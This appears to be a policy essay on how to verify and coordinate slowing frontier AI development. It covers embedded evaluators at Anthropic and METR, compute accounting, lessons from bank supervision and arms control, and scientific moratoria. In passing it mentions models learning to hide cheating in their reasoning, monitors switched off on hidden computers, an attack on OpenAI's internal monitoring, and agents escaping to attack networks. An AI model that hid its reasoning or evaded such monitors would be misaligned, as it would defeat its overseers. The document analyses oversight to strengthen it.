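An ordinary outside tester examines a finished or nearly finished model, but an embedded evaluator has roughly an employee's access. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and talk to staff.

Some breaches can be detected only with access to a developer's internal information. Suppose a protocol forbids developers from penalising a model's written reasoning during training. If the reasoning shows no sign of cheating, a tester with only the finished model can't tell whether the model is honest or has learned to hide its cheating. An evaluator who can read the training settings can check whether the penalty was used. A required waiting period before a new model is used for AI research is even harder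 to check from outside, because breaking it doesn't change the model.

Evaluators also have to know what to ask for. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that inconsistent evaluation methods make results hard to compare. She also said that good surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what the complete agent can do.

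An evaluator who depends on a company may be reluctant to give it bad news. Under the conditions Anthropic sets in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents, but a right to report is weaker than a duty. American law imposes such a duty on the auditors of listed companies. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and management fails to deal with it, the auditor must tell the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it doesn't, the auditor must. Under a similar rule for AI, evaluators wouldn't have to decide whether to embarrass the people they work beside.

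### The record of bank supervision

Amodei's precedent is the examiner who works inside a bank. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the two main federal bank supervisors in the United States, keep permanent teams at the largest banks. Examiners can demand records, rate the bank's condition and tell it to correct faults. Their agencies can fine the bank or remove its executives, and the bank can't send the examiners away. But examiners keep most of their findings confidential. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR can publish its findings but can't order the company to do anything.

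Close supervision seems to make banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from the Federal Reserve, with banks of similar size that were not among the largest in their own districts. The closely watched banks grew just as fast, but their loans were less risky and their earnings steadier.

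In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied what happened when supervision suddenly weakened. In 1983 the regulator of American savings institutions moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the staff left rather than move. Institutions in that district then took more risks and failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere.

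Supervision can also fail even after examiners find the problem. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, three times the average for similar banks, but supervisors had not made it act in time. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if its reports did not trigger any action.

Examiners may also become too close to the bank they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He reported in 2009 that supervisors deferred to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed seven months later, said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed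 her lawsuit without deciding who was right. These supervisors worked for a public institution and had legal powers, so ensuring that AI evaluators aren't paid by the developer would not be enough to stop them from becoming too close to it. Moving evaluators between developers every year or two might help.

Banks have sometimes been able to choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency that had a reputation for leniency and was later abolished by Congress. A protocol that let every developer pick its own evaluator would likewise tempt developers to pick a lenient one.

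### Anthropic's first arrangements

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The money could greatly increase the supply of evaluators, but a partner in a joint investment of that size may not be independent.

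METR's employee-like access followed on 15 October. Six of its staff received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within them. It promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

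METR had by then been studying Anthropic's research for two months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

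This access gave METR a different picture from the public one. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

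If a trigger is set at two, the difference between slightly under two and slightly over two matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after reading the findings that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If crossing such a threshold obliged a developer to stop, rivals would need an insider to tell them that the developer might have crossed it.

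They would also have to take the insider's word for the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason for secrecy in a protocol meant to slow everyone down. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and describe the important ones, so readers know which conclusions they can't check. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report. A government agency cleared to read it could check METR's reasoning without passing the secrets to competitors.

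Rivals might trust an evaluator more if it worked inside all of them and applied the same definitions everywhere. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But an evaluator that holds every developer's secrets would attract thieves. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in one and probed METR's systems in the other, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

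### Whether METR is independent enough

Karpf's point that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority comes from SE Gyges. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes three further complaints:

- METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.
- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
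- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Some of its grant money can also be traced to investors in Anthropic.

METR's published work suggests that it doesn't just tell companies what they want to hear. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research described new vulnerabilities they had found during three weeks of attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. Both companies let METR publish these findings. But neither finding required a company to abandon a valuable model, and nobody knows whether METR or the company would behave as well if one did.

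Money can solve the staffing problem, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It is harder to stop companies from revoking evaluators' access without a law. A shared protocol could treat removing an evaluator as a breach, which would at least alert the company's rivals.

Even a fully independent evaluator may miss what it isn't shown. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's study, and that METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models. A company could hide a project from the staff who deal with evaluators, but the project would still need computers.

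### Accounting for computing power

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies account for their computing power somewhat as they account for money. The scheme would work in five steps:

1. The company lists all its computing power, including what it rents.
2. It classifies each use, for example as AI research, safety research or serving customers.
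3. It regularly reports the totals to an outside auditor, and ideally to the public.
4. The auditor checks that the computers on the list are doing what the company claims.
5. The auditor checks that the company isn't using any other computers.

For the fourth step, an auditor could pick jobs at random, read their code and logs, and rerun small parts of them. For the fifth, the auditor could compare the list of computers with chip purchases, data-centre leases, cloud bills and electricity use. Both checks are needed, because a company could run forbidden work on unlisted computers or label it as safety research on listed ones.

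A fairly small hidden cluster could greatly speed up a company's AI research. Suppose a company lists 100,000 chips and reports that 15,000 of them work on improving capabilities, the full 15% that Larsen and Dean would allow. If it secretly has another 10,000 chips doing the same work, its total computing power is only 10% higher than reported, but its research computing is 67% higher. Under Greenblatt's formula, with the same researchers, its software would improve about 26% faster than rivals believed. If AI did all the research and the AI labour grew in proportion to research computing, the software would improve 67% faster.

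A cluster of ten thousand H100s would be hard to hide from a government. The chips alone draw about seven megawatts, and somebody has to sell, house and cool them. A company could more easily hide the cluster from a private auditor, for instance by renting the chips through a foreign subsidiary.

Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for pacing, short of switching the chips off, depends on this kind of accounting, including rules that don't mention computing power:

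| Rule | A way to cheat that an auditor would have to exclude |
|---|---|
| Limit on research computing | Labelling capabilities research as something else |
| Waiting period before internal use | Doing the research with the version sold to customers, or with another company's new model |
| Approval before training | Training on computers the auditor doesn't know about |
| Compulsory monitoring of AI agents | Switching the monitors off on hidden computers |

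A safety gate also needs chip accounting, because when a company fails a safety test, someone has to confirm that it has stopped. This is a strong argument for including chip accounting in any binding protocol, but simpler measures don't have to wait for it. Embedded evaluators can examine test results and incident reports before the chip inventory is complete.

Audits of computing power don't show how good the research is or whether a model has bad aims. Two companies may each use 15% of their computing power on capabilities while one finds a method that halves the cost of training. An evaluator might notice the better method or signs of bad aims, so the two kinds of check work best together. They would still miss ideas that researchers keep in their heads until the restrictions end.

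### How far a lead allows members to slow

Checking members' compliance does not solve the problem of rivals outside the agreement. A US law could require American companies to join, but not Chinese ones.

Amodei warns, in a passage Berkowitz quotes, that democracies can slow only by as much as they lead. Suppose the members are six months ahead and halve their pace, while the outsider continues at the members' original pace. The outsider gains half a month every month and draws level after a year, when the members are six months behind their original schedule. If the members stop completely, the outsider draws level after six months, and the delay is again six months. However the members distribute the slowdown, they can't delay dangerous AI by more than the length of their lead without losing first place.

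The lead is hard to measure. Scher and colleagues put it at about six months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models by an average of about three months. The best open-weight models in December 2026 were Chinese and still some months behind.

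Comparisons of this kind normally use publicly available models. The leading American companies have better ones in internal use, so their true lead is probably longer than these comparisons suggest, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally good models. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of models trained to do well on them.

The leaders' recent acceleration might give them extra room to slow down. If AI tools that outsiders lack let Anthropic improve its models twice as fast as before, it could return to its old pace without losing ground to an outsider still moving at that pace. This room would not last long, because an outsider six months behind would soon have similar tools.

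Open-weight models create a further problem because nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights or make its users keep the monitors on. Restricting a dangerous model therefore gives members useful time, but not permanent protection. Suppose members restrict their newest model after discovering that it can carry out a dangerous attack. If open-weight developers are six months behind, members have about six months to help potential victims prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

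### When outsiders depend on the leaders

The arithmetic assumes that an outsider's speed doesn't depend on how fast the members go, but the AI Futures Project expects Chinese companies to slow down when American ones do. One reason is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

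Suppose a share *d* of an outsider's progress comes from copying the members and slows down in step with them. If the members have a lead of *L* months, they can then delay dangerous AI by *L*/(1 − *d*) months before the outsider draws level. For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Share of progress that depends on the leaders | Possible delay |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| One quarter | 8 months |
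| One half | 12 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months |

The extra year or two that Amodei wants would therefore be possible without China's participation if Chinese developers owed between half and three quarters of their progress to American ones. Nobody has measured this share, and it would probably shrink as Chinese developers caught up and had less to copy. Even so, a six-month lead could allow more than six months of extra time.

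Lifland warns that if the members delay only their training runs, China could steal the better methods they invent in the meantime and use them first. He therefore wants them to slow software research as well. Better security would help in either case, since it reduces what outsiders can steal during the delay.

### An outsider that accepts a cost

A developer may adopt a safety practice without joining a shared protocol. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

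This is a real loss, because companies also use such skills to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, but it is limited. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up less than a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made. It published the weights in November, so anyone with the right data can now try to train the missing skills back in. The episode is evidence that a Chinese open-weight developer will sometimes sacrifice performance for safety, but Moonshot did not slow down, so it is not evidence that such a developer would give up its place in the race.

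Developers inside a protocol can publish their safety methods so that outsiders can copy their precautions as well as their capabilities. An outsider has more reason to adopt a practice that lowers its system's score on one test by ten points than one that delays its work by six months.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

An agreement with China would remove the limit that the lead imposes, but the two countries would have to agree on who gives up what first. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1946.

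At the time, only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of advisers under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspection alone would not stop a country from building them, because the same mines and plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. They proposed that an international authority should own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments that no country could veto, and specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working.

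Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls. The Americans would have had to give up their bombs before they could check on anyone. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

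The order of the steps may not have been the decisive obstacle, because Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb project and might have refused any plan that left him without a bomb. But each side's proposal required the other to accept the greater risk first, which gave both a respectable reason to refuse.

A similar problem could arise over AI. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls" on chips, because the lead is what allows democracies to slow down at all. The Chinese government, however, may see this as a request to accept inspection and remain behind. If controls on AI had to be complete before either side trusted the other, they might never begin.

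Taking smaller steps at the same time would limit what each side could lose if the other cheated. For example, each country could let the other's inspectors check the reported use of one data centre, and add others only if the first inspections went well. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States start with rules at home and then try to extend them abroad. By then, American inspectors would have tried their methods on American companies, and China could see what it would be agreeing to.

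### The hotline between the United States and China

The two governments took a much smaller step in September 2026. During a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and said it would encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both. A hotline like this helps with accidents and other emergencies, but it doesn't in itself limit what either country builds or allow one to inspect the other.

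A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, the Chinese government might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Their first treaty limiting the number of missile launchers came the following year, so rivals can set up modest channels before they trust each other enough to accept limits.

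How quickly a hotline can spread a warning depends on how quickly its users notice and report an incident. For example, OpenAI would have had nothing to report in the week before it noticed the attack on Hugging Face.

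## Agreements among scientists: nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and later cases

In 1939, seven years before the Baruch Plan, a few physicists tried to keep atomic weapons out of Hitler's reach by agreeing not to publish their findings. No law required this and no government took part. Biologists have since made similar agreements, and their pause in recombinant DNA research in the 1970s is still a well-known model of scientific self-restraint.

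### Keeping fission out of print

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructs the physicists' attempt from letters, telegrams and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried since the mid-1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could produce an enormously powerful bomb. In January 1939 he learned in New York that uranium atoms could split. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons, the particles that cause further splits.

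Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep this work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it. In March, after German troops had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia and experiments at Columbia had found that each split released about two neutrons, Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, as his colleagues wanted.

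Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep the important results secret.

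Joliot-Curie refused within about a week. He disliked secrecy on principle and thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If others published first, his group might also lose the money it needed for research. A mistaken news report had made it seem that the Washington group had already published the French discovery. As far as the French knew, only two refugees were behind the pact, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February, but only about his own experiments, not secrecy.

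On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and the Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published too. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support nuclear research.

Szilard had more success after the war began. In early 1940 he withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and Columbia persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

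The most serious lapse was accidental. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb, without seeing its connection to fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send all papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee approved harmless papers for publication and privately circulated sensitive ones, which Breit expected to publish later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Government secrecy replaced this voluntary system when the United States began its bomb project.

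The physicists hid their results from an enemy while working as fast as they could, so their experience is more relevant to withholding dangerous methods than to slowing down. It suggests that a late and incomplete agreement can still be valuable. But Breit's system relied on the journals, because nearly every important American physics paper passed through a few editors. AI companies don't need journals, and they already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons.

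### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. The group then planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that this could be extremely dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but after consulting colleagues he put the experiment on hold.

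At first only a few laboratories had the skill to make recombinant DNA. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method at a conference, and the audience voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy set up a committee under Berg. In a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment:

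- building plasmids (pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that would give bacteria a new ability to resist antibiotics or make toxins
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself

The eleven signers asked colleagues to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. The signers included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together, so the group was giving up experiments of its own.

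Many biologists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that everyone observed it even though nobody enforced it. An academic biologist would have gained almost nothing by breaking it secretly, because academics earn credit by publishing, which would have revealed the experiment. An AI developer, however, could use a forbidden model privately and profit from it for months.

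### Containment matched to the estimated risk

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how to resume the research. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone. According to Grace, the talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

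The participants voted overwhelmingly to propose resuming most experiments, with stricter precautions for those with greater estimated danger, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. Cohen and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against the proposal, as did Joshua Lederberg.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* sets out the levels of physical containment (P) and biological containment (EK):

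| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | A standard strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
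| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety scientists have checked by feeding it to animals |

Every permitted experiment had both a P level and an EK level, so the weakness of the bacteria gave some protection if the physical barriers failed. That protection was far from complete, because a litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, and about 10,000 of them would survive a spill even at the EK2 rate. Grace adds that the weakened strains proved hardier than scientists had believed.

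The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, which paid for the vast majority of the research. Companies were free to ignore them, but Grace found that they complied more strictly than most universities because they had strong incentives and more money for safety. Competition still caused at least one breach. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the clones and repeated the work.

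Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned it and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. NIH revised its guidelines nearly 30 times, usually to relax them as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated.

AI companies' safety frameworks also match safeguards to estimated danger. But biologists could borrow their strictest precautions, known as P4, from laboratories that already handled the deadliest known germs. Nobody has experience containing an AI much more capable than people, so a protocol can't specify an equivalent of P4 with any confidence.

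### What the participants knew and wanted

Grace wrote her study for MIRI to see what people preparing for advanced AI could learn from Asilomar. The participants at Asilomar had very little data. Some reasoned that natural selection would work against artificial organisms, while others imagined ways altered gut bacteria might spread. The group dealt almost entirely with experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. They also deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

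The scientists wanted to avoid causing an epidemic, but they wanted to get back to work and feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. Berg, Watson and the organiser Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the debate, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake. His admission is a good argument for letting outsiders judge whether an AI developer's model has crossed a danger threshold.

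Some critics think the scientists overrated the danger. Recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe, and biologists later learned that DNA often moves between organisms in nature. Boyer remembered the conference as a "nightmare", and Cohen said that people who disagreed were afraid to speak. Grace found that scientists still dispute whether the participants should have known better at the time. The absence of an epidemic doesn't prove that the precautions were unwarranted, because it can be sensible to guard against an unlikely catastrophe. Pausing a few kinds of experiment for seven months was a small sacrifice for learning more, although the expensive containment rules lasted much longer.

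Other critics, including the historian Sheldon Krimsky, complain that the scientists kept outsiders out of a decision that affected everyone. Few experts in public health or the environment attended. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its view at length. Krimsky suspects the organisers feared that a public disagreement would prompt others to take control. The scientists did avoid federal legislation, so the complaint has some force. But the threat of legislation led them to accept real limits on their work, which suggests that AI companies may be more willing to restrain themselves if they expect a stricter law otherwise.

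Because the danger turned out to be minimal, nobody knows whether the precautions would have prevented a disaster. Grace imagines an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, they halve the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay its destruction by about a month. Grace is also unsure whether the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field if the experiments had looked moderately dangerous on closer study. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that competing researchers can keep to a short pause, but not that they would accept a long one.

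### A year's pause in influenza research

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Critics feared that such a virus might escape, or that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon.

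In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop for 60 days any work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted to give governments and the public time to discuss the research. They continued other influenza work, and Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams both published their ferret results within months. The researchers extended the pause to about a year because 60 days proved too short, and nobody is known to have broken it.

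The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 for countries that had decided how to regulate the work. US-funded laboratories had to wait until the following month for new funding rules. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza and two other viruses. It replaced that restriction with case-by-case reviews in 2017.

The pause shows that researchers can extend an agreement when its original deadline proves unrealistic. But it began only after both teams had made the dangerous viruses, and the people who wanted to resume the work decided when it was safe. An AI protocol could avoid the second weakness by letting an outside body decide when developers have met the agreed conditions for resuming.

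### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but life overwhelmingly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Thirty-eight researchers warned in December 2024 that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). Some of the researchers had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it.

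The scientists did not propose building the bacteria under strict containment. An article in Think Global Health explains that mirror bacteria could be made dependent on nutrients found only in a laboratory, but that someone with moderate training could later remove this safeguard. Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem because people can remove their safeguards after release.

The call has not yet led to a binding agreement. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found no sign of a moratorium in February 2026, although UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended one and several American funders had refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European bodies had supported related work. Scientists have since cut back or abandoned these projects.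 BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported later in 2026 that no group was known to be working on mirror organisms.

This restraint is still easy because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026), Glickstein and colleagues at RAND wrote that making one might become possible in 10 to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations to prevent the creation of mirror life, and one of its four chairs heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* urges the United States to involve China, arguing that secrecy is not feasible and that an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

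Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror organisms would be. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. Zhu and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research.

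They also disagree about where to stop. Nearly everyone accepts research on separate mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs, and hardly anyone defends building a whole mirror bacterium. The dispute is about the steps in between, especially building a mirror ribosome, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Some biologists want to use one to manufacture drugs. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should be well short of a living bacterium, because otherwise even a small violation could be disastrous. AI developers would have the same reason to stop well before a model could seize power.

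### How far AGI developers share these conditions

In 2015 Grace saw two important differences between Asilomar and efforts to make AI safe. Prominent biologists had led the call for caution, which AI researchers rarely did. The biologists were also responding to immediate dangers, while those of AI seemed at least fifteen years away. Both differences have since shrunk. Chief scientists of leading AI companies signed the employees' statement in 2026, and AI agents have already attacked other companies' computers. In other respects, AGI developers are in a much worse position than the biologists were.

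Grace quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that agreement was easier in 1975 because the field was small and less competitive. There are even fewer companies building frontier AI than there were scientists at Asilomar, which should help. But the biologists who signed the 1974 letter could cancel their own experiments, whereas most of the people who signed the employees' statement cannot slow down their companies. The executives who can also have to satisfy investors.

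No funder has the influence over AI developers that NIH had over recombinant DNA researchers. Frontier companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want better models soon. The few companies that supply advanced chips could in principle refuse to sell to a developer that broke a protocol, but they profit from selling as many chips as they can. A government could require them to refuse, though the agreement would then no longer depend on developers' goodwill.

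The biologists also drew a clear line in their 1974 letter, so anyone planning an experiment could check whether it was one of the postponed types. AGI developers have no comparable definition of a dangerous AGI, and both training computation and pretraining loss are poor substitutes. They could still write clear rules for particular practices, such as not penalising a model's written reasoning during training. The 1974 letter is therefore a better precedent for agreeing on minimum practices than for agreeing on a pace of development.

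The largest difference is how much developers would give up by waiting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that forgoing mirror bacteria would sacrifice few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage. AGI is closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, and it could also bring enormous profits. In 1975 few companies had a stake in recombinant DNA. Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products later ended interest in banning the research, and he advises scientists to reach an understanding with the public before commercial interests become involved. AI developers have already missed that opportunity. If American companies paused for as long as the biologists did in 1974 and 1975, they would lose the entire six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimate.

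## Industries that policed themselves: nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and DNA synthesis

The biologists at Asilomar had little money at stake. Companies usually have more to lose by restraining themselves, but American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers, airlines and the firms that make DNA to order have all accepted common safety rules. Some of these rules worked much better than others.

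### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports that utilities cancelled about 100 planned plants afterwards. Companies that had done nothing wrong suffered along with the plant's owner. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the industry *Hostages of Each Other* because one operator's accident could ruin them all. Federal law adds to the shared risk through what the blogger Jack Devanney calls a "suicide pact", which makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers.

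The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. No law requires them to belong, but every American utility with a nuclear plant does. INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know from their own work what a badly run plant looks like. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has called these reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

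James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gives much of the credit to chief executives' involvement. Inspectors brief them in person and give each plant a numerical grade. The chief executives also meet at a conference, where a bad grade is embarrassing because an accident at that plant would hurt all of their companies. INPO keeps the grades confidential, which helps staff speak frankly but prevents the public from judging whether INPO is too lenient.

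A bad grade can also cost money. Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which would make membership nearly mandatory in practice.

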